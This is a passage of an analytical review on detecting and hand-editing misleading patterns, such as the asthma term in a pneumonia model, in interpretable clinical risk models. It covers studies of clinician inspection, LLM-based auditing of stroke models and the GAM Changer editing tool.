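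Age probably explains little of the asthma term, even though patients with asthma were younger in both the Spanish pneumonia study and the Paris study. The Swiss study matched patients on age, Myles and colleagues found that adjusting for age barely changed their result, and the pneumonia model already has a separate age curve.

Two other differences mattered more in the British data. Patients with asthma were more likely to have used inhaled steroids before they fell ill, and more likely to reach hospital within four days of their first symptoms. When Myles and colleagues added both features to their analysis, the odds ratio for asthma rose from 0.51 to 0.73, and its confidence interval included 1. Adding the two features shrank the asthma term by about half, from −0.67 to −0.31 on the log-odds scale, even though the terms in both versions of the model accurately showed how each calculated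 its predictions.

The inhaled steroids may not have been what protected these patients. Myles and colleagues found that the drugs were associated with better outcomes only in people with asthma. *Allergic Airway Disease Prevents Lethal Synergy of Influenza A Virus-Streptococcus pneumoniae Coinfection* suggests, based on this finding, that they don't in themselves protect against influenza. The evidence that they help in pneumonia is even weaker. Terraneo and colleagues found that inhaled steroids made no difference to outcomes among their patients with asthma. *Relationship between the Use of Inhaled Steroids for Chronic Respiratory Diseases* covers 473 pneumonia patients with asthma or other chronic lung disease. Those on inhaled steroids were more likely to be admitted to hospital, but steroid use was not significantly linked to intensive care or to death within 30 days, though only 10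 patients died.

Steroids given in hospital are another possibility. Among American patients hospitalized in the 2009 flu pandemic, 61% of those with asthma received oral or intravenous steroids, compared with 29% of those without, according to *Asthma in patients hospitalized with pandemic influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection*. Myles and colleagues found that this treatment was associated with better outcomes in patients with asthma and worse outcomes in everyone else. Doctors may have given steroids to patients without asthma mainly when those patients were already deteriorating.

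Part of the difference may come from how hospitals record diagnoses. In the sepsis data, only 1 of the 125 patients with stable asthma also had a code for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), compared with 12.7% of the patients without asthma. Coders seem to have treated the two diagnoses as alternatives, which put almost all the COPD patients in the comparison group. Huang and colleagues adjusted for this, but a simple comparison of death rates would not. Coders may also leave asthma off the record of a dying patient with many graver diagnoses, which would make recorded asthma a sign of milder illness.

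Asthma might also give some real protection. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a parasitic infection pushed mice towards the kind of immune response typical of asthma and improved their survival of abdominal sepsis. This is far from showing that asthma helps people with pneumonia.

Each cause would call for a different edit.

| Possible cause of the low death rate | What happens to the benefit at home | What to do with the asthma term |
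|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | The patient loses it | Raise it, perhaps above zero |
| Early arrival at hospital | The patient keeps much of it | Retrain with time since first symptoms as a feature |
| Regular inhaled steroids | It lasts while the patient takes them | Retrain with steroid use as a feature |
| Steroids given in hospital | The patient loses it unless a doctor prescribes them for home | Raise it if patients at home would go without |
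| Diagnostic coding | There was never a benefit | Set it to zero |
| The immune response in asthma | The patient keeps it | Leave it alone |

Several of these causes could be operating at once. The pattern has appeared in enough infections that chance alone probably doesn't explain it. The intensive-care account is plausible for the hospitals in the pneumonia data, but the evidence for it is still mostly the doctors' recollection of their own practice. Counting how many of the patients with asthma went to intensive care would be a simple first check. None of the studies measures what happens to patients with asthma whom doctors send home.

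Long-term evidence supports physicians' belief that asthma is dangerous, and that belief might tempt them to skip this work. *Additive effects of coexisting respiratory comorbidities on overall or respiratory mortality* (Yeo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) followed 19,319 Korean adults with newly diagnosed asthma for about nine years. The adults with asthma had an overall death rate 13% higher than that of people without asthma, and their death rate from respiratory disease was 2.6 times as high. In Sweden, *Asthma and treatment with inhaled corticosteroids* (Ekbom, Quint and colleagues) found that people with asthma were about three times as likely to be hospitalized with pneumonia.

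But these figures include the risk of falling ill, while the pneumonia model concerns people who are already ill. If a group is three times as likely to enter hospital with pneumonia and a third as likely to die once admitted, its members die of pneumonia in hospital about as often as anyone else. A physician who makes the asthma term positive because asthma is a known danger may be using evidence about the wrong risk.

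### The dispute over post hoc explanations

People could ask these questions about asthma only because they had seen the model's asthma term. Users of a black box have to rely on a post hoc explanation to find such a pattern, and several critics have argued against relying on such explanations.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) that an explanation that matched the black box for every patient could replace it, and that any other explanation must be wrong for some patients. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of patients is wrong for the other 10%, and a doctor may have no way of knowing which group a patient belongs to. Rudin also argues that readable models don't have to be less accurate, especially on data with meaningful features such as age and blood results.

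*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) mainly concerns decisions about individual patients. A heat map may show which part of a chest X-ray affected a prediction, but not what about that part mattered. Doctors can then assume that the model relied on whatever seems medically sensible. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather hospitals test models thoroughly, on their own patients and on patients elsewhere, than require explanations.

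*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic et al., 2021) adds that post hoc explanations can give users a false sense of understanding, and that two similar patients may get different explanations. It argues that regulators should focus on evidence that a model is safe and effective, including clinical trials where appropriate.

The asthma pattern shows a weakness in the advice to rely on testing. A model that contains it can pass a test even at another hospital, if doctors there treat asthma the same way. A trial might detect the harm, but only after some patients had gone home, and it might miss harm to a small group. This is a good reason to look inside a model before using it, which favours readable models. Post hoc explanations have a more modest use, since even an incomplete one can lead someone to suspect a problem and then check for it by querying the black box directly.

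### A blind audit of 32 stroke models

Liu and Yang (2026) tested this use in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They used 25 features from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries, to predict two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. For each outcome, they trained a logistic regression, an EBM, boosted trees and a neural network on the earlier patients and tested them on the later patients.

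All eight models had an AUC between 0.789 and 0.794. The two readable EBMs scored 0.794, and the neural networks did slightly worse. At least on these data, Rudin is right that a hospital would give up no accuracy by choosing a readable model.

Liu and Yang then made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy. This gave them 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones. In a third of the flawed models, they subtracted 1 from the log-odds of a subgroup, such as women with a certain visual defect. This would lower a predicted risk of 21.5% to 9.2%. In another third, they reversed the effect of an established risk factor, so that drowsiness, for example, lowered the predicted risk. In the rest, they added a step of 1 in the log-odds at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke began.

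The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI. It could make up patients and receive the risk model's predictions for them, but it couldn't see the risk model's internals or the real patients' records. It audited each risk model three times without knowing which ones had flaws. In each audit it had to write a formula that imitated the risk model, list the risk model's problems, and list any relationships that doctors wouldn't expect.

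On average, the formulas reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds, compared with 95.9% for a simpler formula fitted by an analyst. But the analyst's formula had 42 terms, while the others had a median of 128. Liu and Yang acknowledge that a clinician can't take in a formula that long at a glance.

Rudin's objection still applies to the neural networks. The formulas' log-odds differed from the networks' by 0.269 on average, enough to turn a predicted risk of 5% into 3.9% or 6.4%. With an admission threshold of 5%, the formula and the network could lead to different decisions about whether to admit the patient. In a separate test on the two clean networks, giving the auditor the networks' internal weights hardly improved the formulas.

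The auditor was much better at finding the planted flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%) and listed it first in 68 of those 69. The three runs on each model always agreed on whether the flaw was found, so the result rests on 24 models, not 72 independent attempts, and the confidence interval is 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals.

A purpose-written script that used no language model found all 24 flaws, but the comparison isn't even. The script was written to look for the three kinds of flaw and was given a list of established risk factors, while the auditor had to rely on its own medical knowledge. The auditor's prompt also named the three kinds of flaw, and most of the flaws were large, so the study doesn't show how well a language model would find a subtle flaw or one of an unexpected kind. The study covers only one language model and one much-analysed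 public dataset, and results from that dataset may have been in GPT-6 Astra's training data.

The auditor also reported many other problems. Before the runs, Liu and Yang had set a rule for checking each reported problem against the model's average behaviour, and 655 of the 1,089 checkable reports (60%) failed it. In 412 of these, the model did contain what the auditor described, but the effect was below the rule's minimum of 0.25 in log-odds. Nearly all of these effects were small steps in the boosted trees and EBMs, with a median size of 0.15, enough to raise a risk from 10% to 11.4%. Another 79 reports were true for some patients. Liu and Yang could not find the remaining 164 problems in the models. They devised these categories after seeing the results, so the breakdown is less reliable than the 60% figure.

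The EBMs drew the most reports, an average of 22.5 per run, compared with 1.5 for logistic regression. An EBM's curves consist of steps, such as the jumps at 67 and 86 in the pneumonia model, and a reader who looks for oddities will find many. Even among the clean models, 21 of 24 runs produced at least one reported problem.

The auditor's reports that a risk factor pointed the wrong way are the closest match to the asthma pattern. Liu and Yang could check 113 of these reports, and only 22 passed. At least 21 of those 22 described reversals that Liu and Yang had planted.

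Liu and Yang also tested whether faithful readings of the clean models were true of patients. The auditor found 601 relationships that were not on a list of established risk factors, and 68 of them (11%) held in the later patients. Random pairs of features with a random direction held 6% of the time. A standard statistical search of the training data produced 101 candidates, of which 28% held. When Liu and Yang first discarded every relationship that failed a check on the training data, the two methods did about equally well, at 33% and 30%. To hold, a relationship had to be statistically significant in about 7,600 patients, so some weak but real ones may have failed. Even so, most of the unlisted relationships in these models were probably noise.

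The asthma pattern would probably have passed this test, since later patients at the same hospitals would have received the same care. Checking a model on later patients can expose a pattern that arose by chance, but it can't show whether a persistent pattern depends on treatment that patients would lose if physicians followed the model's predictions.

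## How well clinicians judge which patterns are wrong

To recognize a pattern that depends on past treatment, clinicians need knowledge that isn't in the records. The doctors on the pneumonia project recognized the asthma pattern but missed others. One of the few studies in which clinicians reviewed a whole model and decided what to remove comes from the intensive care units of a German hospital.

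### Four hours with 85 curves

Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, built a model to help doctors decide when a patient can leave intensive care. It predicts whether a patient who moves to an ordinary ward will return to intensive care or a similar unit, or die, within three days. As with pneumonia, a prediction that is too low can lead doctors to move a patient away from care they need. The data covered 15,589 stays at University Hospital Münster between 2006 and 2019, and 891 of them (5.7%) were followed by a return or a death.

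The researchers computed 1,423 features, such as the lowest heart rate in the last four hours, from 169 recorded variables. Nobody could check a curve for every feature in a reasonable time, so an automatic procedure picked 80 important single-feature curves and then 5 terms for pairs of features.

Two senior physicians and the model's developer inspected the resulting EBM. One physician worked in these units, and the other was responsible for the department's data systems. Before they started, the three chose four problems that could justify removing a curve. For each curve, they agreed on what it showed, noted any problems and decided whether to keep it. The work took four hours, or about three minutes per curve. They found problems in 33 of the 85 curves and removed 18.

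| Problem | Curves with the problem | Of these, removed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces unfair differences in care | 0 | 0 |
| Artifact of how the data came about | 8 | 6 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Nobody can tell what it means | 17 | 10 |
| Any of these | 33 | 18 |

The rows add up to more than the totals because some curves had more than one problem.

The inspection worked best on partial thromboplastin time, a test of how long blood takes to clot. The model assigned a lower risk to patients whose longest clotting time in the last three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. The team recognized from histograms of the patients' values that in 2019 the hospital had changed how it measured clotting time. The dip in risk came from the old procedure for heart surgery patients and would not hold for future patients. Someone from another hospital might have noticed that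 the values had shifted, but probably wouldn't have known why. The team removed all five of the model's curves based on this test, each of which covered a different stretch of time or a different summary of the readings.

The conflicts with medical knowledge are harder to assess. One involved hematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells. Doctors expect risk to rise as hematocrit falls, but the model's risk was high between about 25% and 28.5% and lower on both sides. (The paper shows this curve among those the team removed, but its full list marks it as kept.) The shape may be noise. It may also reflect treatment, as the asthma pattern probably does, if doctors gave transfusions to the patients with the lowest hematocrit and those patients then did better.

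None of the four problems specifically covers patterns caused by past treatment, though the team could have counted such a pattern as an artifact. They were likely to notice one only if it also looked medically wrong, as the asthma term did. For example, they kept the age curve although they couldn't explain its peak at 60.

The team found no curve that reproduced unfair differences in care, but this is weak evidence that the model reproduced none. The final model did not include patients' sex, and Hegselmann and colleagues note that the automatic selection may have dropped features that would have exposed a hidden cause.

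### Whether the inspection improved the model

Hegselmann and colleagues' conclusion that the inspection improved the model's performance on held-out patients holds only in comparison with some of the earlier versions.

Because so few patients returned, the researchers relied mainly on the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who return, and recall is the share of returning patients whom the model flags. The area averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of patients who return, here roughly 0.06.

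| Version of the model | Precision-recall area | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,423 single-feature curves | 0.151 | 0.652 |
| 80 single-feature curves | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| The same 80 plus 5 pair terms, as inspected | 0.113 | 0.646 |
| 67 single-feature curves, after inspection | 0.119 | 0.680 |

The final model beats the 85-curve version that the team inspected on both measures because the team removed all five pair terms, judging that nobody could interpret them. An EBM learns its single-feature curves first and adds pair terms afterwards, so deleting the pair terms should leave the 80-curve model, which scored 0.130 and 0.681. A comparison of test scores, with no physician involved, would also have favoured removing them.

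In their other decisions, the physicians removed 13 single-feature curves. This lowered the precision-recall area from the 80-curve model's 0.130 to 0.119 and left the AUC almost unchanged. These differences are small, since the scores typically varied by about 0.02 when the researchers split the data by time in five ways.

A lower score wouldn't prove the physicians wrong, because removing a pattern like the asthma term should make the model predict less well for patients who received the past care. The clotting-test curves are different, because a pattern from an old procedure should already fail on the most recent patients. The held-out patients came from the end of the study period, so removing those five curves alone might have raised the score. The researchers report only the combined effect of all the removals.

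Even after inspection, the model predicted returns with only modest accuracy. At a threshold that flagged half of the patients who returned, about one in nine flagged patients returned.

### Explanations that come too easily

The Münster team noted in comments written as they worked that they tended to come up with explanations for curves without clear evidence. They also noted that when a curve was hard to understand, they tended to assume it reflected something real.

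When people defer to the model in this way, they don't edit the curves they understand least. An invented explanation can lead a team to keep an artifact because someone thinks of a biological reason for it, or to remove a real effect because someone attributes it to treatment.

The format was part of the difficulty, because doctors usually judge a patient from many measurements and from how the illness has developed, whereas a risk curve shows how risk varies with a single number from a fixed period. One curve showed how risk varied with the spread of a patient's carbon dioxide readings over the last day, and the team could not work out what it implied for patients.

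Data scientists also invent explanations. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), watched 11 of them examine a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Six saw the curves of a GAM, and five saw plots from SHAP, a post hoc method that divides a prediction among the features. Among other changes to the data, the researchers had set the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predicted income peak sharply at that age.

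Only 4 of the 11 participants showed any suspicion about the ages. On average they found 2.5 of the six problems in the exercise, though they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One participant, who was reading a GAM, said of the peak, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, and those who saw a GAM were more sceptical than those who saw SHAP plots, which is a point in favour of readable models. But few people in any group expressed a specific suspicion, and about two thirds of all participants leaned towards rating the model ready for use. One person who saw the rearranged plots came up with a story about education, marriage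 and race to explain them, and decided that it made sense.

These participants were not experts on income, and physicians who read curves about their own patients may do better. Still, Kaur et al. (2024) cite several later studies in which professionals and lay people trusted such tools too much. Language models can also readily generate explanations. One explanation from GPT-4 was that more aggressive care might account for a dip in the pneumonia model's creatinine curve. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) treat this as a hypothesis for experts to check.

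### Twelve doctors and eight terms

The Münster team reached a single joint verdict on each curve, so their study can't show how often a second team would have agreed with them. Hegselmann and colleagues expected low agreement and had evidence for it from an earlier experiment in the same department.

In that experiment, reported in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) showed 12 doctors eight terms from a model that predicts death in hospital among intensive care patients. Four were curves for single features and four were terms for pairs of features. The researchers chose half of the terms because they fitted medical knowledge and half because they contradicted it, though they found it difficult to decide which terms did which.

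After a ten-minute video, the doctors answered 83% of the yes-or-no questions about the terms correctly, and they typically felt certain that they understood the terms. They also said whether they would include each term in the model. Their agreement on this, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10), where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

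Doctors who read the curves accurately did not necessarily agree with each other. The four medical specialists made no mistakes when they read values off the plots, but their alpha for agreement was −0.06. The four doctors with a scientific background had an alpha of 0.21, but because the group was so small, the confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 0.52.

Hegselmann and colleagues think that the doctors applied different standards. Some included many terms and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others included only terms that matched what they knew. The question allowed this because it didn't say what decision the prediction would inform. Two doctors could reasonably have given different answers about the same curve if one imagined a forecast of deaths and the other a discharge decision. After the later study, Hegselmann and colleagues suggested that a clear scenario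 for using the model would allow more specific rules for removing curves. Such rules might raise agreement, but the Münster studies didn't test this.

Clinicians agree much more about whether an explanation is useful than about which patterns are wrong. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten cardiologists and internists rated different ways of explaining a risk model that used features such as blood pressure and cholesterol. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.71. If a hospital only asked its doctors whether a model's curves were helpful, it could easily mistake their agreement on that for agreement about which curves are right.

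### Same explanation, different edits

People can accept the same explanation for a curve and still disagree about what to do with it. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, asked seven data scientists to try editing software on a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan. One of the model's curves showed the predicted chance of repayment rising as debt went from 0% to 3% of income, staying level until 8% and then falling. People with no debt therefore looked riskier than people with a little. One suggested task was to raise the score at the low end.

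Five of the seven thought the low score made sense, because people without debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway. One wanted the curve to move in only one direction, and argued that other features, such as the number of open accounts, would capture inexperience. The other didn't want the model to penalize people for having no debt.

A third participant was uncomfortable with the change and would have asked finance experts first. A fourth kept the overall shape but smoothed out small bumps, believing they came from overfitting. The fifth was wary of manual edits in general and thought it more objective to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern.

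More facts about borrowers might have persuaded some participants, but not the one who thought it wrong to penalize people without debt. Similarly, physicians who agree about why patients with asthma survived may disagree about how many unnecessary admissions to accept.

The seven were volunteers from an online forum for users of GAM software, and only two worked in healthcare. Such disagreements occurred in this group, but it is too small to show how common they are among clinicians.

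### Seeing the reason for a wrong prediction

Physicians have to notice a model's error before they can correct it. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomized experiment, published in JAMA in 2023, on whether explanations help clinicians notice such errors. In the experiment, 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was the cause.

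Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with an explanation. According to the University of Michigan, the explanation was a heat map of the chest X-ray.

The researchers also showed participants models they had deliberately trained to be biased. The heat maps for these models clearly marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Participants who saw only the biased predictions scored 11.3 points below their baseline, and those who also saw the heat maps scored 9.1 points below it. This difference could easily be due to chance.

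The experiment is stronger evidence against relying on bedside overrides than against carefully inspecting a readable model. Its participants used heat maps, which are poorer aids than risk curves, and judged one patient at a time, but someone editing a readable model can see at once that a feature lowers the predicted risk of everyone who has it.

More recent work also suggests that explanations of single predictions help little. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025), a review of studies across medicine, found that whether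 the AI was correct and how clinicians felt about AI beforehand had more consistent effects than explanations did.

Clinicians may also prefer explanations that agree with what they already think. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), seven clinicians wanted explanations that fit their mental model, and a senior neonatal doctor favoured one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Four said that a plausible explanation could either reinforce or challenge their view. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) lists confirmation bias among the risks in earlier research. A physician editing a model may therefore give little scrutiny to curves with a familiar shape, even though past treatment can produce a familiar shape as easily as a strange one.

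### Learning from patients' outcomes

Physicians who miss an error when they read a model might still notice it later from how their patients do. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 105 physicians, who each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The physicians saw AI labels that described half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were wrong, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

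They gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The right answer for both groups was 50, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group.

In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians again gave it more often to patients with the "high" label (78% versus 37%). They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for that group and 47.2 for the other, though the correct rating for both was zero.

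Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial. The physicians had no prior knowledge of the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental or had passed earlier tests, so some deference to it was reasonable. But the experiments also show how physicians' decisions can limit what they learn, because a physician who seldom gives the drug to one group sees few treated patients in that group.

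### What clinicians know that the records lack

Clinical experience comes from the same past care as the records, so it has the same main gap. But clinicians also know things that the records lack, and how much to trust this knowledge depends on how easily someone else can check it.

Knowledge of how a hospital produces its data is the easiest kind to check. If a physician says the laboratory changed its clotting test in 2019, the laboratory can confirm the date, and the developer can compare values from before and after. This knowledge is also local, so two doctors who work on the ward might do better than a panel of eminent specialists from elsewhere.

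Physicians also know whom they treated first and why, information that databases seldom record. The pneumonia specialists used this knowledge to explain why the program had linked asthma to a lower risk of death, but only after they had heard the result. If the program had linked asthma to a higher risk, they could have explained that just as easily, since asthma makes breathing harder. When physicians could have explained either result, their explanation is weak evidence until the records support it.

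Physicians can guard against hindsight by writing down the shape they expect a curve to have before they see it. The Münster team set its list of possible problems in advance but judged each curve while looking at it.

General medical knowledge helps most when it rests on trials or well-understood physiology. An editor who has good reason to believe severe oxygen shortage is dangerous should distrust a curve that makes it look safe. Much of what physicians believe has weaker support, and some of it comes from habit. Vinas and colleagues note that medical training encourages most physicians to follow established guidelines and classifications unless they have strong reason to question them. This usually protects patients, but it can keep outdated beliefs in use.

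For many years, doctors avoided giving beta blockers, which slow the heart, to patients with heart failure because they expected the drugs to make the condition worse. Large trials later showed that beta blockers help many of these patients live longer. Before those trials, a physician who saw that a risk model predicted a lower risk of death for heart failure patients on beta blockers could have removed that pattern because it contradicted medical knowledge. The physician's objection would have been mistaken, even if the pattern had arisen because doctors gave the drugs only to their healthier patients.

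## What an edit changes in the model

A physician who decides that a curve is wrong still has to choose a new shape for it. That choice determines which patients' predictions change and by how much. The edit leaves the rest of the model unchanged, including any other terms that reflect the same pattern.

### Redrawing a curve

Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, the software their seven data scientists tried, so that physicians and others who don't write code could edit a GAM. It runs in a web browser and shows one risk curve at a time. The curve is a row of steps, called bins, each with one score for a range of values. The user draws a box around some bins and picks a tool to change their scores.

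The delete tool sets the selected scores to zero. The align tool gives every selected bin the same score, such as the leftmost bin's. The interpolation tool draws a straight line from the first selected bin to the last, which turns a sudden jump into a slope. Users can also drag bins up or down by hand.

Another tool uses isotonic regression to keep part of a curve from falling. Wherever a bin scores lower than the one before it, the tool gives both bins their average score, weighted by the number of patients in each. It repeats this until no drops remain. In an invented example, three neighbouring bins have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the last two contain 30 and 70 patients. Those two bins both get a score of 0.36. The curve no longer falls, but the 30 patients in the second bin now have a lower predicted risk, so a physician who uses this tool for safety should check whose predicted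 risk it lowered.

GAM Changer has three panels for checking an edit. The metric panel recalculates the model's accuracy and AUC for all loaded patients, for those in the selected bins, or for a group such as women. The feature panel lists the features on which the selected patients differ most from the training patients as a whole. The history panel keeps a dated record of every edit and lets the user undo edits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these panels do not prevent a user from adding a harmful bias or manipulating predictions on purpose.

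Editing no longer requires special software. In InterpretML's *Interpretable Classification*, a tutorial for an open-source library that trains EBMs, one line of code forces an age curve to rise.

### One patient near the threshold

Suppose a hospital admits everyone whose predicted risk is above 8%. A patient with asthma has predicted log-odds of −2.6, of which the asthma term contributes −0.3.

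| Invented example | Asthma term | Total log-odds | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | −0.3 | −2.6 | 6.9% | Home |
| Term deleted | 0 | −2.3 | 9.1% | Admit |
| Term reversed | +0.3 | −2.0 | 11.9% | Admit |

Either edit gets this patient admitted, but neither would change the decision for many others with asthma. Deleting the term multiplies the odds of death by 1.35, which is enough to admit patients whose original prediction was between 6.1% and 8%. Reversing the term also admits those between 4.6% and 6.1%. A patient who started at 3% moves to 4.0% or 5.3% and goes home in both cases. An editor can count the past patients in these ranges to estimate how many extra admissions each edit would cause.

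Deleting a term can also affect patients who don't have the condition it represents. Caruana and colleagues centre each curve so that its scores average zero across the training patients. If one patient in ten has asthma and scores −0.3, the other nine must each score about +0.03. Removing the whole term also removes that small addition. The predicted risk of a patient without asthma would fall from 8.1% to 7.9%, and the patient would go home. In GAM Changer, an editor can avoid this by changing only the score for having asthma, but that raises the model's average prediction.

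### The pneumonia edits

Wang and colleagues tried the software on a GAM with an AUC of 0.853, trained on the same 14,199 pneumonia patients as before. A machine-learning researcher made the edits during a video call, after discussing them with a physician and two other researchers. The paper describes edits to two features, age and asthma.

The model's predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100, to about the level of someone 30 years younger. The team had no robust evidence that people over 100 were at lower risk, and the physicians feared depriving them of care. They therefore raised the predicted risk for this group to match that of slightly younger patients.

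To measure the effect, they had loaded 5,000 randomly chosen training patients, of whom 28 were in the edited range. The edit turned two correct predictions of survival into false alarms, so accuracy across the 5,000 fell by 0.0004. The feature panel showed that the 28 patients were disproportionately women.

The small drop in accuracy is little evidence that the edit was right. Even if the model had gone from right to wrong on all 28 patients, accuracy across the 5,000 would have fallen by only 0.0056. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that measures covering all patients are not very sensitive to such edits. Because the model was trained on these same patients, almost any change was likely to make it fit them slightly worse. Accuracy also depends on how high a patient's predicted risk must be for the software to count it as a predicted death, and Wang and colleagues don't state that cut-off.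 At an admission threshold of 5%, the edit might have changed the decision for more of the 28, or for none.

The team also smoothed the jump between ages 86 and 87, where the predicted chance of death rose by 4.89%. They drew a straight line from 81 to 87, which raised the predictions for patients in between and left those for older patients unchanged. If the jump arose because doctors treated the oldest patients less well, this edit raises the predicted risk of people in their early eighties as if they had also received worse care. This would probably lead to some unnecessary admissions.

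Finally, they deleted the effect of having asthma. *GAM CHANGER* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the software, reports that this raised the score for asthma from −0.2 to 0. With an admission threshold of 5%, the edit would mean admitting patients with asthma whose original predicted risk was between 4.1% and 5%. Wang and colleagues call the edit conservative because one could argue that asthma should raise the risk, but they want further experiments before raising the score above zero. They don't report how many patients the edit affected, or describe any edit to the terms for chronic lung disease and chest pain, whose effects Caruana and colleagues had suspected of having the same cause as asthma's.

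The 2021 paper presents these edits, with the same 28 patients and two false alarms, as a hypothetical example of what doctors might do. So the physician on the later call was probably reviewing problems the researchers had already found, which is easier than finding them in an unfamiliar model.

### The sepsis edits

In the second case, a physician found and edited the curves while three researchers watched and discussed each change. The model was meant to predict whether a child should receive treatment for sepsis. It was trained on 26,564 patients from one large hospital and had an AUC of 0.865. Its features were seven measurements, such as temperature, and 83 keywords from the note on why the child had come in. Breathing rate and blood pressure were recorded as differences from the normal value for the child's age.

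| Feature | Odd pattern in the curve | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Peak near 96°F | Straight line from 95°F to 96.5°F |
| Temperature | Dip at 103–104°F | Levelled |
| Temperature | Small dips at 104–105.5°F | Forced to rise |
| Breathing rate | Risk falls when the rate is more than 21 below normal | Levelled |
| Breathing rate | Fluctuations from 7 to 40 above normal | Forced to rise |
| Systolic pressure | Risk falls when pressure is more than 15 below normal | Levelled at a score of 0.38 |
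| Systolic pressure | Fluctuations around 60 to 80 above normal | Straight line |
| Systolic pressure | Jump beyond 95 above normal | Left alone |

Forcing the breathing-rate curve to rise removed its fluctuations and kept most of a plateau between 8 and 28. Many children in that range have bronchiolitis or asthma and are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis. A straight line from 7 to 40 would also have removed the fluctuations, but it would have erased the plateau.

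Only 19 of the 5,000 children loaded had a blood pressure reading more than 20 below normal, and most such readings were probably measurement errors. The physician still raised the predicted risk for these children, reasoning that missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm. The jump in predicted risk at high readings also came mostly from readings that were probably errors, and the physician left it in place for the same reason.

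Unlike the other edits, the one at 96°F removes a peak, which lowers the predicted risk for children at that temperature. The physician saw no physiological reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F. This argument is sensible, but a preference for false alarms over missed cases doesn't support lowering the predicted risk, so this edit needs better evidence than the others. Wang and colleagues report no measurements of how any of the sepsis edits affected the model's predictions.

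### A model of what doctors did

The sepsis model's training data recorded whether each child received treatment for sepsis, not whether the child had sepsis or died of it. The scores in its temperature curve therefore reflect how likely doctors were to treat a child, although Wang and colleagues describe the curve as showing the risk of dying from sepsis.

The dip at 103–104°F may be an example. The physician suspected that doctors had first given these children drugs to lower the fever and waited to see how they responded, so treatment for sepsis began too late to count in the period the model covers. Levelling the dip corrects the model in one place where someone noticed a problem.

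Other gaps leave no visible dip in the risk curve. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of every 1,000 children with a vague complaint have sepsis, and doctors recognize and treat 12 of them. The model learns a risk of 1.2% instead of 2%. The eight missed children count as healthy in both the training and test data, so the error doesn't show up in the model's AUC. To correct the curve by hand, an editor would need to know how many cases the doctors missed, and these records don't contain that number.

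Editing can also leave the model's output without a clear meaning. The output originally estimated the chance that doctors would treat a child, but after the edits it combines that estimate with one physician's view of which children are in danger. To fix this, researchers would have to change the outcome the model is trained to predict, for example by having specialists review each child's later records and decide who had sepsis, and then retrain the model.

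### Terms that still carry the pattern

Once an editor deletes the asthma term, two patients who differ only in whether they have asthma get the same prediction. Real patients with asthma also differ from others in other ways. The pneumonia model has features for wheezing, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and at least the last two lower the predicted risk. Caruana, in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds an obstructed airway to the list. A patient with asthma and chronic lung disease still gets the reduction for lung disease after the editor removes the one for asthma.

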